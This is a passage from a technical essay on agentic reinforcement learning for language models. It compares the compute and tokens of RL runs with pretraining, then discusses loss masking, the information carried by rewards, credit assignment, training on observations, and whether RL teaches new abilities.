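A reinforcement learning run could produce billions of actions. Lambert's slides include a Microsoft AI chart of a million episodes from one day of a production run. The median number of turns per episode was 1 for mathematics, 13 for general tool use, 89 for web research and 249 for software engineering. The mixture of tasks is unknown, but if the average were 100 turns per episode, the run would produce 100 million turns a day and reach 5.9 billion in about two months.

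In this example, the compute comparison also depends on whether it is made in operations or GPU-hours. With the same GPU-hours as pretraining, reinforcement learning performs only 31% as many operations if the model writes every token, and 53% as many if 60% of the tokens are observations. To match pretraining in operations, it would need 3.25 times as many GPU-hours in the first case and 1.9 times as many in the second.

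Conversions from money have the same problem. Epoch AI uses the cost of DeepSeek-V3's pretraining to convert hundreds of millions of dollars of spending into more than 10²⁶ FLOP. In reinforcement learning, the same money would buy only about a third to a half as many FLOP.

### The speed of sampling

The value of k has the largest effect of any hardware assumption. Halving both the 40% and the 4% would not change the result, because the formula depends only on their ratio.

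Commercial model prices suggest a low value. For Composer 2.5, Cursor charges $0.50 per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens, five times as much. Prices are an indirect guide because they include a profit margin, and because a company with many customers can process their requests together, which makes sampling more efficient.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training suggests a higher k. Its share of GPU time was roughly 8 to 20 times its share of tokens. If slow sampling was the only reason for that difference, solving the formula for k gives about 20 to 60.

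The highest value comes from *PEARL* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026), which directly measured how GPUs spent their time while a model with 30 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active, practised software repairs. In one interval, the GPUs read 96.68% of the tokens in 26.48% of the time. The model sampled the remaining 3.32%, which took 73.52% of the time. Reading a token was therefore about 81 times as fast as sampling one.

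| k | Basis | Tokens if all are model-written | Tokens if 60% are observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Cursor's prices | 5.6 trillion | 8.0 trillion |
| 10 | Worked example | 3.5 trillion | 5.9 trillion |
| 20 | R1-Zero, high token estimate | 2.0 trillion | 3.9 trillion |
| 60 | R1-Zero, low token estimate | 0.7 trillion | 1.6 trillion |
| 80 | Zhu and colleagues | 0.5 trillion | 1.3 trillion |

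The measurement by Zhu and colleagues also provides a check on the 4%. Between interruptions, each GPU sampled about 400 tokens per second. At 2 operations per token for each of 3 billion active parameters, that is 2.4 trillion operations per second, or about 0.24% of an H800's peak speed. The figure is low partly because of the small scale. At each sampling step, a GPU loads the model's parameters from memory once and uses them to sample a token for every episode it is running. A large developer can run more episodes on each GPU, so it may reach 4%.

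### Run time is not GPU time

Zhu and colleagues also timed whole training steps for an 8-billion-parameter model. Rollout, the stage that produces the episodes, took 81.8% of the run time, even though it had 32 GPUs and the updates had only 8.

This measurement offers a way to estimate the number of tokens without knowing k. If an update takes as long per token as pretraining does, then at equal GPU-hours the ratio of tokens equals the share of reinforcement learning's GPU time that goes into updates. In the worked example that share is 23% or 39%. It is tempting to conclude that it was 18.2% in this experiment, the part of the run time left after rollout. But rollout used four times as many GPUs, so the times need weighting:

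18.2 × 8 ÷ (18.2 × 8 + 81.8 × 32) = 5.3%

A developer with this division of GPU time would process about 0.05 reinforcement learning tokens per pretraining token, or 0.8 trillion for a model pretrained on 15 trillion tokens. An estimate based directly on run time would be 2.7 trillion, more than three times as many.

The 5.3% share still excludes the time GPUs spend idle. The system runs rollout and updates at the same time on separate GPUs, and rollout takes 4.5 times as long as updates with this allocation. The update GPUs therefore wait for most of each step, and counting that time lowers the share to 4.4%.

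Adding GPUs speeds up the run but makes it less efficient. When Zhu and colleagues raised the number of rollout GPUs from 16 to 24, rollout time fell by only 10.3%. Doubling the number to 32 cut it by 19.2%, so the same episodes took about 62% more GPU time than with 16. A developer that adds GPUs to finish sooner can therefore report a much higher share of GPU-hours without generating more tokens.

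### What else lowers the totals

Many developers discard groups of episodes with identical rewards. If this removes half the agent's episodes from training, the model learns from 3.7 trillion tokens instead of 5.9 trillion, and the example's 0.39 falls to 0.25. Sampling then takes up more of the GPU time, so the model and its environments produce more text, about 7.4 trillion tokens. When a developer discards many episodes, the number of tokens produced can therefore be a poor guide to the number used in training.

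Some developers use each episode for more than one update. If the example used each token for two updates, its total would fall to 4.2 trillion tokens, with each token counted once.

Environments cause delays that extra GPUs cannot remove, because each call has to wait for the previous reply. Zhu and colleagues calculated that even with unlimited rollout GPUs, and each group of GPUs handling a single episode, an average episode would take 216 seconds. An update would take 164 seconds, so the GPUs reserved for updates would be idle about 24% of the time.

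Other language models also take up some of the compute. Lambert notes that developers use them to grade tasks whose results a simple program cannot check. These models also monitor agents, and OpenAI estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much compute as the inference being monitored. If a developer includes grading and monitoring in its reinforcement learning budget, the number of tokens per GPU-hour falls.

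Training without an environment may cause the largest reduction in actions. If half the GPU time in the example went to mathematics and other tasks without tools, agentic training would shrink to 3.0 trillion tokens, of which 1.8 trillion would be observations. At 1,000 tokens per action, that is 3.0 billion actions. The other half of the GPU time would add 1.7 trillion reasoning tokens and no actions.

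These reductions multiply. Suppose half the GPU time goes to training without tools, the developer discards half the episodes, and waiting, grading and monitoring use a quarter of the GPU time. The model then learns from 1.4 trillion tokens of agent episodes, including 0.8 trillion observation tokens and 1.4 billion actions. With k = 80 instead of 10, the total falls to 0.25 trillion tokens, including 0.15 trillion observation tokens and 250 million actions. Those 250 million actions amount to one for every 60,000 pretraining tokens, and are still about 16 times the highest estimate for Rufus-Air.

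### The developers' statements in tokens

The table below applies the conversion to the statements that compare post-training or reinforcement learning with pretraining. It assumes a 15-trillion-token corpus for every model, k = 10 and 60% observations, and leaves out the reductions above. Where the developer's unit is uncertain, either column could contain the correct figure.

| Statement | Size relative to pretraining | Tokens if the unit is GPU-hours | Tokens if the unit is operations |
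|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | over 10% | over 0.6 trillion | over 1.1 trillion |
| Grok 4 | about 100% | 5.9 trillion | 11 trillion |
| Composer 1.5 | over 100% | over 5.9 trillion | over 11 trillion |
| Composer 2.5, DataCamp's estimate | about 570% | 34 trillion | 64 trillion |

The assumption that 60% of tokens are observations fits Cursor's models best. For Grok 4 and DeepSeek-V3.2, which also trained on tasks without tools, the figures in the GPU-hours column are probably too high. If Grok 4 had generated every token itself, the total would be 3.5 trillion.

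The Composer 2.5 figures also look too high because of the number of tasks they would require. At 200,000 tokens per episode, 34 trillion tokens would require about 170 million episodes. Cursor never trained Composer 2 on the same prompt twice, and *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article in the newsletter *The Batch*, reports that the company followed the same recipe for Composer 2.5. Assuming 16 episodes per prompt, Cursor would have needed more than ten million different tasks, and even more if the episodes were shorter. Continued pretraining, slow sampling or idle GPUs could account for much of the 85%, or DataCamp's estimate could be wrong.

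Amodei's dollar amounts can be converted into tokens using the price of GPU time. At $2 per GPU-hour, $1 million buys 500,000 GPU-hours, 18% of the total used for DeepSeek-V3's full training. For a model of that size, the formula gives about 0.6 trillion reasoning tokens. At the slower rate estimated for R1-Zero, the result would be 0.13 to 0.35 trillion. $0.1 million would buy a tenth as many.

OpenAI has not published the o1 figure from which the tenfold increase to o3 is measured. If o1 had generated as many tokens as DeepSeek's R1-Zero and R1 runs combined (36 to 98 billion), and o3's answers had taken as much compute per token as o1's, o3 would have generated 0.4 to 1 trillion tokens. Using DeepSeek's total for o1 is a guess based on the models' similar benchmark scores.

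Anthropic's upper limit requires an assumption about the size of the model. Nesov guesses that the Claude Opus 4 models may have about 450 billion active parameters. Pretraining a model of that size on 15 trillion tokens takes

6 × 450 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 4.1 × 10²⁵ operations

so a total of 10²⁶ leaves at most 5.9 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning. At 8 operations per parameter, that is enough for about 16 trillion tokens. But a model that used 5 × 10²⁵ operations in total, half the limit, would have room for only 2.6 trillion. Anthropic's statement therefore allows reinforcement learning to have used more tokens than pretraining or far fewer.

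The estimate for Anthropic and OpenAI combined is the hardest to apply to a single model. It puts compute for post-training and reinforcement learning in late 2026 at 7.9 times that for pretraining, which the worked example's 0.39 would convert to 47 trillion tokens. But SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o. One pretraining run can support many months of post-training, and during that time the compute a company is using for pretraining is a poor guide to how much that base model took.

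The companies' total also includes experiments. In the training of Olmo 3, development work took 91–93% of the GPU-hours for reinforcement learning. If development work took 90% of the two companies' post-training compute and none of their pretraining compute, the 47 trillion tokens would fall to 4.7 trillion, spread over every model the companies were training.

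## Which tokens the model is trained to predict

Pretraining trains the model to predict every token, but in agentic reinforcement learning developers usually use a loss mask to exclude some tokens, mainly observations, from the loss, the quantity that training optimises. The totals so far include these excluded tokens.

### The masked objective

Wang, Genadi and colleagues (2025), in *AgentFly*, a software framework for training agents, write the mask as a number M for each token, which is 1 if the model wrote the token and 0 otherwise. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to this kind of training, lists the cases: reasoning, tool calls and the final answer get a 1, while tool results and retrieved passages get a 0. In simplified form, the training step minimises

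loss = − Σ M_t × A × log P(x_t | x₁, …, x_{t−1}) ÷ Σ M_t

where A is the advantage of the episode that contains token x_t, and the sums run over all tokens in a group of episodes. Setting A and M to 1 everywhere gives the pretraining loss, averaged over tokens.

Most training programs use a more cautious version, which replaces the logarithm with the token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote it. Once this ratio has moved too far from 1 in the intended direction, the token stops contributing to the update. On the first update after sampling, the ratio is exactly 1 and both versions change the parameters in the same way.

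*ReToolSQL* (2026), on an agent that answers questions by querying databases, gives two reasons for the mask. Without it, training would teach the model to recite the rows a database happened to return, and would reinforce text the model never chose. Failed episodes have a negative advantage, so an unmasked update would also make the model treat the environment's real replies as less likely. In *Tool-Star* (2025), removing the mask for a 3-billion-parameter model with several tools made the reward quickly collapse to −1. Earlier experiments with a single tool had different results, and the paper suggests that feedback from several tools may make training less stable.

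The following episode is a shortened version of the invented leap-year repair, with three turns.

| Part of the episode | Tokens | Mask |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 400 | 0 |
| Turn 1, reasoning: a plan | 60 | 1 |
| Turn 1, action: print the function and run its test | 30 | 1 |
| Turn 1, observation: source code and error message | 600 | 0 |
| Turn 2, reasoning: the diagnosis | 300 | 1 |
| Turn 2, action: edit the function and rerun the test | 150 | 1 |
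| Turn 2, observation: the test passes | 100 | 0 |
| Turn 3, final answer | 80 | 1 |

The mask is 1 for 620 of the 1,720 tokens. If this episode is one of two successes in a group of eight, its advantage is +1.73, and the update pushes up the probability of all 620 tokens with the same weight, so each token of the edit gets no more credit than a token of a polite phrase in the final answer. In a failed episode from the same group, every token the model wrote gets a weight of −0.58, even if the diagnosis was correct and only the edit contained a mistake.

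The 700 observation tokens still influence the update, because the probability of each token in the diagnosis depends on the source code and error message before it. The update reinforces the diagnosis as a response to that particular message. With a different message, the model would have written a different diagnosis, and the update would have reinforced that text instead. The reward also depends on the environment, since the episode succeeds only because the test passes after the edit. Training can therefore make the model better at using error messages without making it better at predicting them.

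Training can also leave out some of the model's own tokens when software condenses an agent's history partway through an episode. A Hugging Face article, *Agentic RL: Token-In, Token-Out Done Right*, describes a workaround that sets the loss mask to 0 for everything up to the last such change. An episode of tens of thousands of tokens may then contribute only its final few hundred. Cursor avoids this for Composer 2 by training on every piece of the episode.

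### One bit per episode

However many tokens have a mask of 1, they all share one score. In an essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Toby Ord compares the information in that score with the information in pretraining text. The unit is the bit, the amount one learns from the toss of a fair coin. A pass-or-fail reward gives one bit if the model succeeds half the time, and less if the result is easier to guess. At a success rate p, the average is

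bits per episode = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

which comes to 0.81 at a success rate of 25% and 0.08 at 1%.

In pretraining, every token provides information. Picking one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits, or about 11 if the prediction accounts for how common each token is. Ord puts the figure at about 3 bits for most of training, when the context makes the next token fairly predictable. Three bits corresponds to giving the correct token a probability of one in eight.

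If a model writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning for one pass-or-fail score, it gains at most 0.0001 bits per token, 30,000 times less than in pretraining. An agent that writes a million tokens per episode gains 3 million times less per token than in pretraining.

The totals for whole runs are just as far apart. At 3 bits per token, DeepSeek-V3's 14.8 trillion pretraining tokens carry about 44 trillion bits, or 5.6 terabytes. Rufus-Air's general and search agent stages had 229,376 episodes, so pass-or-fail rewards would carry at most 29 kilobytes. The gap remains large even in the worked example where reinforcement learning takes as many GPU-hours as pretraining. The agent's episodes there contain 5.9 trillion tokens, which at 200,000 tokens per episode is about 30 million episodes and at most 3.7 megabytes of rewards.

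These figures are upper limits, and Ord acknowledges that a model may learn much less in either kind of training. Some bits are also more useful than others. Predicting the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board takes many bits and teaches the model little, while knowing whether an attempt succeeded is nearly always useful. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's large gains in mathematics, for example, came from at most 1.3 megabytes of rewards.

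Ord's explanation for such successes is that reinforcement learning deepens the skills it targets but adds little breadth. Pretraining covers thousands of subjects that no developer had in mind, so earlier models had abilities that surprised even the people who released them. Ord expects fewer such surprises as training shifts towards reinforcement learning. This is a hypothesis, and the number of bits alone cannot confirm it.

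Developers can also raise the amount of information per episode by giving partial credit, though Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from a finely graded score. Scoring each turn would add more. DeepSeek's longest agent episodes averaged 157 turns, so a pass-or-fail score for every turn would provide up to 157 bits instead of one. The model writes 16,000 to 28,000 tokens in such an episode, so it would still get 300 to 540 times less information per token than in pretraining.

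However, the one-bit limit applies only to the score. An agent's observations are also new information, and some of it reaches the parameters indirectly. If the model copies a function's name from a file into a successful edit, the update makes the model more likely to produce that name in that context. Ord's calculation better fits reasoning without tools, where only the score comes from outside the model.

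### Credit for reasoning and credit for actions

If every token the model writes gets the same weight, reasoning gets most of the credit wherever actions are short. In *Resolving Action Bottleneck*, He, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied this in Qwen models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, using Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle), FrozenLake (in which the agent crosses slippery ice), 4×4 Sudoku and WebShop (a simulated online shop). Before training, action tokens made up 2.6% to 15.3% of what the models wrote.

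To find out which tokens mattered, the researchers kept a frozen copy of the model and computed an "energy" at each token:

E_t = − log Σ exp(score of v)

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary, and the scores are the raw numbers the model turns into probabilities. He and colleagues interpret a higher energy as greater uncertainty about what comes next. They also ran several episodes on each task and measured how much the rewards varied.

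On Sokoban with the 3-billion-parameter model, tasks with higher average energy in the action tokens tended to have more varied rewards (rank correlation 0.537). For reasoning tokens, the correlation was about zero. The researchers call this concentration of the signal in a few tokens the "action bottleneck".

The proposed remedy, ActFocus, gives reasoning tokens a weight α below 1 and action tokens a weight of at least 1, which increases where the energy is high. In the Sokoban example, 3.9% of the tokens are action tokens. With α = 0.1, they make up 29% of the total weight, even without the increase for high energy. The table shows success rates at the end of training with PPO, a common reinforcement learning method.

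| Environment and model size | Equal weights | ActFocus |
|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, 3 billion | 26.2% | 37.5% |
| FrozenLake, 3 billion | 16.6% | 27.0% |
| Sudoku, 0.5 billion | 16.2% | 81.4% |
| Sudoku, 1.5 billion | 81.2% | 95.7% |
| WebShop, 3 billion, correct item bought | 22.7% | 36.7% |

Reasoning still needs some of the credit. The best α for Sokoban was 0.1, but 0.3 worked better for WebShop, where the agent has to reformulate searches and compare products. With α = 0, training on WebShop eventually collapsed.

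The improvements in success rates are stronger evidence than the correlation, which comes from one environment and shows only which tasks have uncertain outcomes. Both may fail to carry over to coding agents. A move in Sokoban takes a few tokens, but an edit to a program can take hundreds. In the workloads described earlier, Qwen models often spent more than half their output on tool calls. With so many action tokens, equal weights would no longer favour reasoning. For short actions, though, the result supports counting calls instead of tokens, since about 4% of the text in the Sokoban runs determined everything the environment did.

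Another way to distribute credit is to compare actions the model took from the same state in different episodes. GiGPO does this without additional scores. *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compares GiGPO with the standard group method. In ALFWorld, a text-based simulator, a 1.5-billion-parameter model completed 87.6% of the household tasks after training with GiGPO and 70.0% after training with the standard method. On search questions, a 3-billion-parameter model did slightly worse with GiGPO (41.2% against 43.9%). In ALFWorld, at least, both the small amount of information in the reward and the way training distributed the reward were limiting the model.

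### Recorded episodes as training text

When developers train a model on recorded agent episodes as ordinary text, they use no rewards, and the model learns to predict the observations too unless the developers mask them.

*daVinci-Dev* (2026) applies this to Qwen2.5 models with 32 and 72 billion parameters during mid-training, a stage after pretraining. Most of the data only resembles an agent's work, and no agent ran anything to produce it. The team took about 10 million GitHub pull requests, which are proposed changes to software projects, and arranged each one in the order an agent might work: the problem, the full contents of the relevant files, then the edits. Another language model wrote summaries and clearer descriptions of the edits. The resulting 68.6 billion tokens include no test results after edits and no unsuccessful searches, since the files shown are the ones the developers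 ended up changing.

The remaining data comes from real environments. The team let another model, GLM-4.6, attempt repairs in working copies of software projects, up to four times per task. This gave about 74,000 episodes with 3.1 billion tokens, or some 42,000 tokens each. Three-quarters of the episodes failed their tests, and the team kept those too. It used the successful episodes three times:

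3 × 0.7 billion + 2.4 billion = 4.5 billion tokens

Real environments supplied 6% of the 73.1 billion tokens in mid-training. The team applied no mask at this stage, so the models learned to predict error messages and test results as well as GLM-4.6's actions. In the fine-tuning that followed, the team masked the tool results, as is usual.

The table gives the share of problems each model solved on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software repairs. All the models had the same fine-tuning on the successful real episodes.

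| Mid-training data | 32 billion parameters | 72 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.0% | 56.6% |
| Reconstructed pull requests | 54.1% | 58.2% |
| Pull requests and real episodes | 56.1% | 58.5% |

Adding the real episodes gained 2.0 points for the smaller model and 0.3 for the larger, which is one or two problems out of 500. But these gains probably understate the value of real episodes, because every model in the table was fine-tuned on the successful ones. Without fine-tuning, models that had seen only the 4.5 billion tokens from real environments solved 43.7% and 47.1% of the problems. Adding 41.9 billion tokens of pull requests raised these scores to 49.9% and 54.8%. In these experiments, the models could work as agents without fine-tuning only if their mid-training included real episodes.

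These comparisons add or remove whole episodes, so they cannot show whether predicting the observations helped or whether the models benefited only from imitating GLM-4.6's actions.

Meta used far more data of this kind for its Code World Model (*CWM*, Meta FAIR CodeGen Team, 2025). The 32-billion-parameter model trained on 8 trillion tokens of ordinary text and code, then on 5 trillion tokens of mid-training data. About 30% of the mid-training data, or 1.5 trillion tokens, was made to teach the model what code does when it runs. Much of this data records Python programs running one line at a time, with the values of the variables after each line. Meta calls each line an action and the values an observation, although no model sent these lines to an environment.

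The data also includes 3 million episodes in which other language models tried to repair software. Meta kept both successful and failed attempts because it wanted the model to learn how environments respond. The observations were too repetitive to be worth predicting in full, so Meta trained the model to predict only a random half of them. If these episodes were as long as daVinci-Dev's, they contain about 126 billion tokens. At 20 to 60 turns each, they contain 60 to 180 million actions, compared with the estimated 5 to 15 million that Rufus-Air took during its own training.

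A model can also generate such recordings itself. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) starts from recordings of an expert. At each point in a recording, the untrained model proposes several other actions, a program carries them out, and the model learns to predict the results. For example, an agent learning to book flights might enter an invalid date and learn to predict the error message. This training requires no reward. The resulting data can be up to ten times as large as the expert's recordings. The model then learns to imitate the expert's actions.

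Across eight environments, agents trained this way did better than agents that only imitated the expert. They could match imitation while using half the expert data or less, and they were a better starting point for reinforcement learning.

### Predicting observations during reinforcement learning

Several groups in 2026 combined the two kinds of training. Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues (2026), in *ECHO*, a method from Microsoft Research, trained agents that work in a command-line terminal. They kept the masked objective for the model's own tokens and added an ordinary prediction loss for the terminal's output:

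total loss = masked reinforcement learning loss + λ × average of −log P over the observation tokens

This differs from removing the mask because the new term always makes the real output more likely, even in a failed episode. The term needs no extra episodes and almost no extra computation, since the update already processes the observations.

With λ = 0.05, the method improved results for all three starting models. On 100 held-out tasks similar to the training tasks, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model solved 63.7%, compared with 54.9% after standard training. On the harder benchmark TerminalBench-2.0, its success rate rose from 2.70% to 5.17%, but this was an increase of only 11 successes, from 12 to 23, in 445 attempts (five at each of 89 tasks). A model first trained on about 15,000 expert recordings barely improved on that benchmark, from 7.64% to 7.87%.

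The researchers also measured how well the models predicted terminal output in episodes generated by a larger model. Standard reinforcement learning, which masks those tokens in the loss, hardly changed the models' predictions, even though they solved more tasks. With ECHO, the 14-billion-parameter model's loss per observation token fell from 0.24 to 0.07 on the held-out tasks.

These measurements also show how much information the mask leaves out. Before training, the two Qwen3 models had a loss of 0.24 to 0.46 nats (0.35 to 0.66 bits) per observation token. That is much less than the 3 bits per pretraining token, because terminal output is often predictable. At this rate, the 700 observation tokens in the three-turn example would still carry about 240 to 460 bits, while the reward carries at most one bit.

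With too much weight on prediction (λ = 0.2), some runs collapsed into episodes whose output was easy to predict but useless. Shrivastava and colleagues also took a model already trained with ECHO, switched off the reward and continued training with the prediction loss alone. At the best point in each run, success rose by 10.0 points on Python scripting tasks and by 5.2 on another set of terminal tasks, but fell by 3.9 on a third set. They suspect that the terminal's output in the third set was less informative about which action to take next.

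One difficulty with training on observations is that much of what an environment returns is noise, such as product names, identification numbers and random strings. Lu and colleagues therefore train the model to predict observations only after actions for which the model's uncertainty was high. They also use a loss of 1 − p instead of −log p, where p is the probability of the correct token. For a token at p = 0.01, the gradient with respect to the token's logit has a size of 0.99 with −log p but only about 0.01 with 1 − p, so unpredictable tokens have little effect under the second loss. In ALFWorld, adding this loss to the standard group method raised the success rate from 70.0% to 77.9% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 77.6% to 80.6% for a 7-billion-parameter model.

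Other methods train the model to predict only selected observations, or to predict something else in their place. *Model What Matters* (2026) uses the model's next response to choose which observations to predict. *Beyond Next-Observation Prediction* (2026) argues that an agent needs only the information that affects its next decision. Its method has the model write what it believes about the environment and which open questions could change its next action. This scored up to 6.3 points higher than predicting the observations.

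Better results do not prove that better prediction caused them. Che, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* by rewarding a 7-billion-parameter model for predicting the next observation. They trained one version on the true observations, another on observations taken from unrelated moments, and a third with rewards decided by a coin toss. The table gives results for ALFWorld tasks in which the prompt lists the possible actions.

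| Training | Correct predictions | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.75% | 11.48% |
| True observations | 57.00% | 37.30% |
| Mismatched observations | 27.25% | 34.55% |
| Random reward | 52.75% | 30.41% |

Training with mismatched observations made the model's predictions much worse but kept 89% of the gain in completed tasks, and training with random rewards kept 73%. All three kinds of training made the model less likely to get stuck in loops or attempt actions that failed. When the prompt did not list the possible actions, the model trained on true observations did worse than the other two.

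This result does not apply directly to ECHO, which trains on the real output instead of rewarding a separate written prediction. But the comparison of ECHO with standard training did not include a version trained on mismatched output, so some of ECHO's gain could have a similar cause.

### Tokens that belong in both counts

If every observation is masked out of the training loss, pretraining tokens and observation tokens can be counted separately. Training on recordings makes the two harder to distinguish, as does training the model to predict observations.

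| Training | Who took the actions | Does the model learn to predict the observations? |
|---|---|---|
| Usual agentic reinforcement learning | The model itself | No |
| Usual fine-tuning on recordings | Another model or a person | No |
| daVinci-Dev, real episodes in mid-training | GLM-4.6 | Yes |
| Code World Model, agent episodes | Two other models | About half |
| Early experience | Mostly the model itself, before training | Yes |
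| ECHO | The model itself, throughout training | Yes |

The real episodes in daVinci-Dev count as pretraining text because another model took the actions. ECHO's observation tokens belong in both counts, because they result from the model's own actions and the model learns from them in the same way as from a web page. Counting them only as pretraining tokens would hide that they resulted from the model's actions, and leaving them out of the pretraining total would understate how many tokens the model is trained to predict.

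So far the overlap is small. If each of ECHO's 500 steps used 16 tasks with 16 episodes per task, the run had 128,000 episodes. With a context of about 16,000 tokens, these episodes contained at most 2.1 billion tokens, or 0.014% of DeepSeek-V3's corpus. The overlap could matter more at the scale of the largest developers. In the worked example with equal GPU-hours, a loss like ECHO's would add 3.6 trillion observation tokens to the 15 trillion prediction targets from pretraining.

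## What a ratio of counts says about learning by intervention

Rufus-Air, the largest of the open agent runs, took roughly one action for every 1 to 6 million tokens in DeepSeek-V3's pretraining corpus. It is tempting to infer from such a ratio that a model learned very little by acting. But the inference also depends on how much each action and each token taught:

learned by acting ÷ learned from text = (actions ÷ pretraining tokens) × (learning per action ÷ learning per pretraining token)

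Counting gives only the first factor on the right. At one action per million tokens, acting and reading would contribute equally if the model learned as much from an average action as from a million average tokens of text. The second factor is hard to measure and probably isn't constant. It should fall when a model repeats the same experience, and it may depend on what the model already knows from text.

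### Repetition and variety

With group sampling, many of a run's actions come from repeated attempts at the same tasks, often in only a few kinds of environment. If the model learns less from its tenth attempt at a task than from its first, the number of actions overstates how much it learned.

*How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how much variety matters. It describes a run's data by the number of distinct environments, the number of distinct tasks, and the number of episodes for each pairing of a task with an environment. An environment here consists of a set of tools, a way of storing data, rules for how calls change that data, and a method of checking the result. For mathematics, a Python tool that keeps variables between calls and one that discards them count as two environments, while a new problem is only a new task.

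In the main experiment, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model solved mathematics problems with a Python tool. The researchers varied one of the three numbers at a time and held the others at 256 environments, 10,240 tasks or 8 episodes per pair. When they varied environments or tasks, every run had the same number of episodes:

256,000 task-environment pairs × 8 episodes = 2.05 million episodes

Each of these runs had 1,000 updates and a little over 5 billion tokens. The researchers converted the success rate on held-out problems into a loss, L = −log(success rate), and fitted the curve

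L = K × D^(−α) + L∞

where D is the number they varied and L∞ is the loss that would remain however large D became. A larger exponent α means that more data of that kind helps more.

| What the researchers increased | Range | α, main experiment | α, equal tokens in every run | Cut in removable loss from doubling, equal tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environments | 8 to 256 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 24% |
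| Tasks | 320 to 10,240 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 16% |
| Episodes per pair | 1 to 32 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 5% |

With the equal-token exponents, halving the removable loss would take nearly 6 times as many environments, 14 times as many tasks, or about 5,800 times as many episodes per pair. The last figure is far outside the tested range. The three exponents ranked in the same order in all 21 combinations of model, training method and type of task, including software repair and web browsing. The researchers claim only this order, not the exponents' values, because the values differed between model families. Adding tasks had almost no effect when there were few environments.

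The success rates in the paper don't fit such steep curves. In a preliminary sweep with the same model and type of task, doubling the environments from 256 to 512 raised success from 31.2% to 31.5%. With an exponent of 0.41 and the researchers' estimate of 0.10 for L∞, it should have risen to about 41%. Also, eight environments and 10,240 tasks allow at most 81,920 different pairs, so a run with 256,000 pairs must have repeated many of them. The runs with the fewest environments or tasks were therefore also the most repetitive, and some of the benefit attributed to variety may come from avoiding repetition.

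Comparisons that need no fitted curve are more convincing. In software repair, a model trained in 64 environments built from one code repository solved 18.0% of the test problems, while a model trained with the same compute in 64 environments built from eight repositories solved 26.1%. In a larger test, a 14-billion-parameter model reached 51.3% on mathematics when the researchers divided the budget according to their exponents, but 42.9% when they used most of it on extra episodes. The preliminary sweep suggests that a few repeats are useful, since going from 2 to 8 episodes per pair raised success from 25.4% to 30.6%, but going from 8 to 32 added only 0.6 points.

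Rufus-Air's general agent stage used 64 episodes per task, so many of its actions may have taught it little, which supports the inference. But in the study, success rates differed between runs with different numbers of environments, even though the runs had the same number of episodes, nearly the same number of tokens, and so probably similar numbers of actions. If the order of the exponents holds, the raw number of actions is the weakest measure of experience, because it rises just as much with another attempt at a familiar task as with a first attempt in a new environment. The study doesn't test whether longer episodes help, because the researchers counted episodes rather than actions.

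Narrow experience can also transfer. None of the repositories in the software repair test appeared in training, so the gain from 18.0% to 26.1% came from practice on other repositories. However, the largest model in these comparisons had 14 billion parameters, and the software training used at most 11 repositories.

### Choosing among existing behaviours

Even varied practice might teach a model little if the model only learned to choose more reliably among things it could already do. Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* that reinforcement learning has this effect in mathematics, and call it "sparse policy selection".

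One study compared three base models with four versions trained by reinforcement learning. At every position in a base model's answer, it recorded which token the base and trained models each ranked first. These tokens differed at 1–4% of positions. There, the trained model's top token was usually the base model's second or third. It was outside the base model's top five at only 0.01–0.12% of all positions. The differences were concentrated where the base model was uncertain about the next token.

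The researchers then let the base model write an answer, replacing its token wherever the trained model ranked another token first. The base model's accuracy rose to match the trained model's. This was inevitable, because both models always chose their top-ranked token, so correcting every disagreement made the base model write the same text as the trained one. In a more informative test, they used the trained model's token wherever the base model's uncertainty exceeded a threshold, whether or not the two models disagreed there. This changed at most 8.3% of tokens. Accuracy matched the trained model's for one of the four model pairs, came close for another and improved substantially for the other two.

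Small changes to individual tokens can still produce a very different answer. If training changes 1% of the choices in a 5,000-token answer, that is 50 choices. Suppose the base model gave each of the new tokens a probability of 0.3. It would make all 50 of those choices with a probability of

0.3^50 ≈ 7 × 10^(−27)

The base model might reach the correct answer by another route, so this calculation doesn't prove that training created a new ability. But a model can produce familiar tokens at every step and still write a solution that the base model would almost never write.

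Akgül and colleagues also built a training method, ReasonMaxxer, which changes the model mainly at the uncertain positions. It needs a few hundred of the base model's own answers to a few dozen problems that the model solves only some of the time. On six mathematics benchmarks it matched or beat standard reinforcement learning at about a thousandth of the cost. Akgül and colleagues take this as evidence that reinforcement learning teaches few new abilities. It is also evidence against judging how much a model learns by the number of its attempts, since training on a few hundred of the model's own graded attempts worked at least as well as a full training run on these benchmarks.

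All of these models solved problems without tools. An agent's best next step may depend on an error message it could not have predicted, and Akgül and colleagues did not test that case.

Another way to test for new abilities is to give a model several attempts at each problem and count the problem as solved if any attempt succeeds. If training only makes a model choose better among solutions it could already produce, its average success should rise, but the base model should catch up when both have many attempts. Akgül and colleagues cite work by Yue and colleagues in which base models did better than trained ones when given many attempts.

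In the *Composer 2 Technical Report*, by contrast, Cursor reports that both average and best-of-several performance rose throughout reinforcement learning, on held-out tasks and on its own coding benchmark. Cursor concludes that training did more than reweight a fixed set of solutions. This is the most relevant result for agents, because Composer 2 learned by using tools.

However, the result is also compatible with selection unless the number of attempts is very large. Suppose a model solves a problem in 1% of attempts before training and 10% afterwards. The chance of at least one success in 16 attempts then rises from

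1 − 0.99^16 ≈ 15% to 1 − 0.90^16 ≈ 81%

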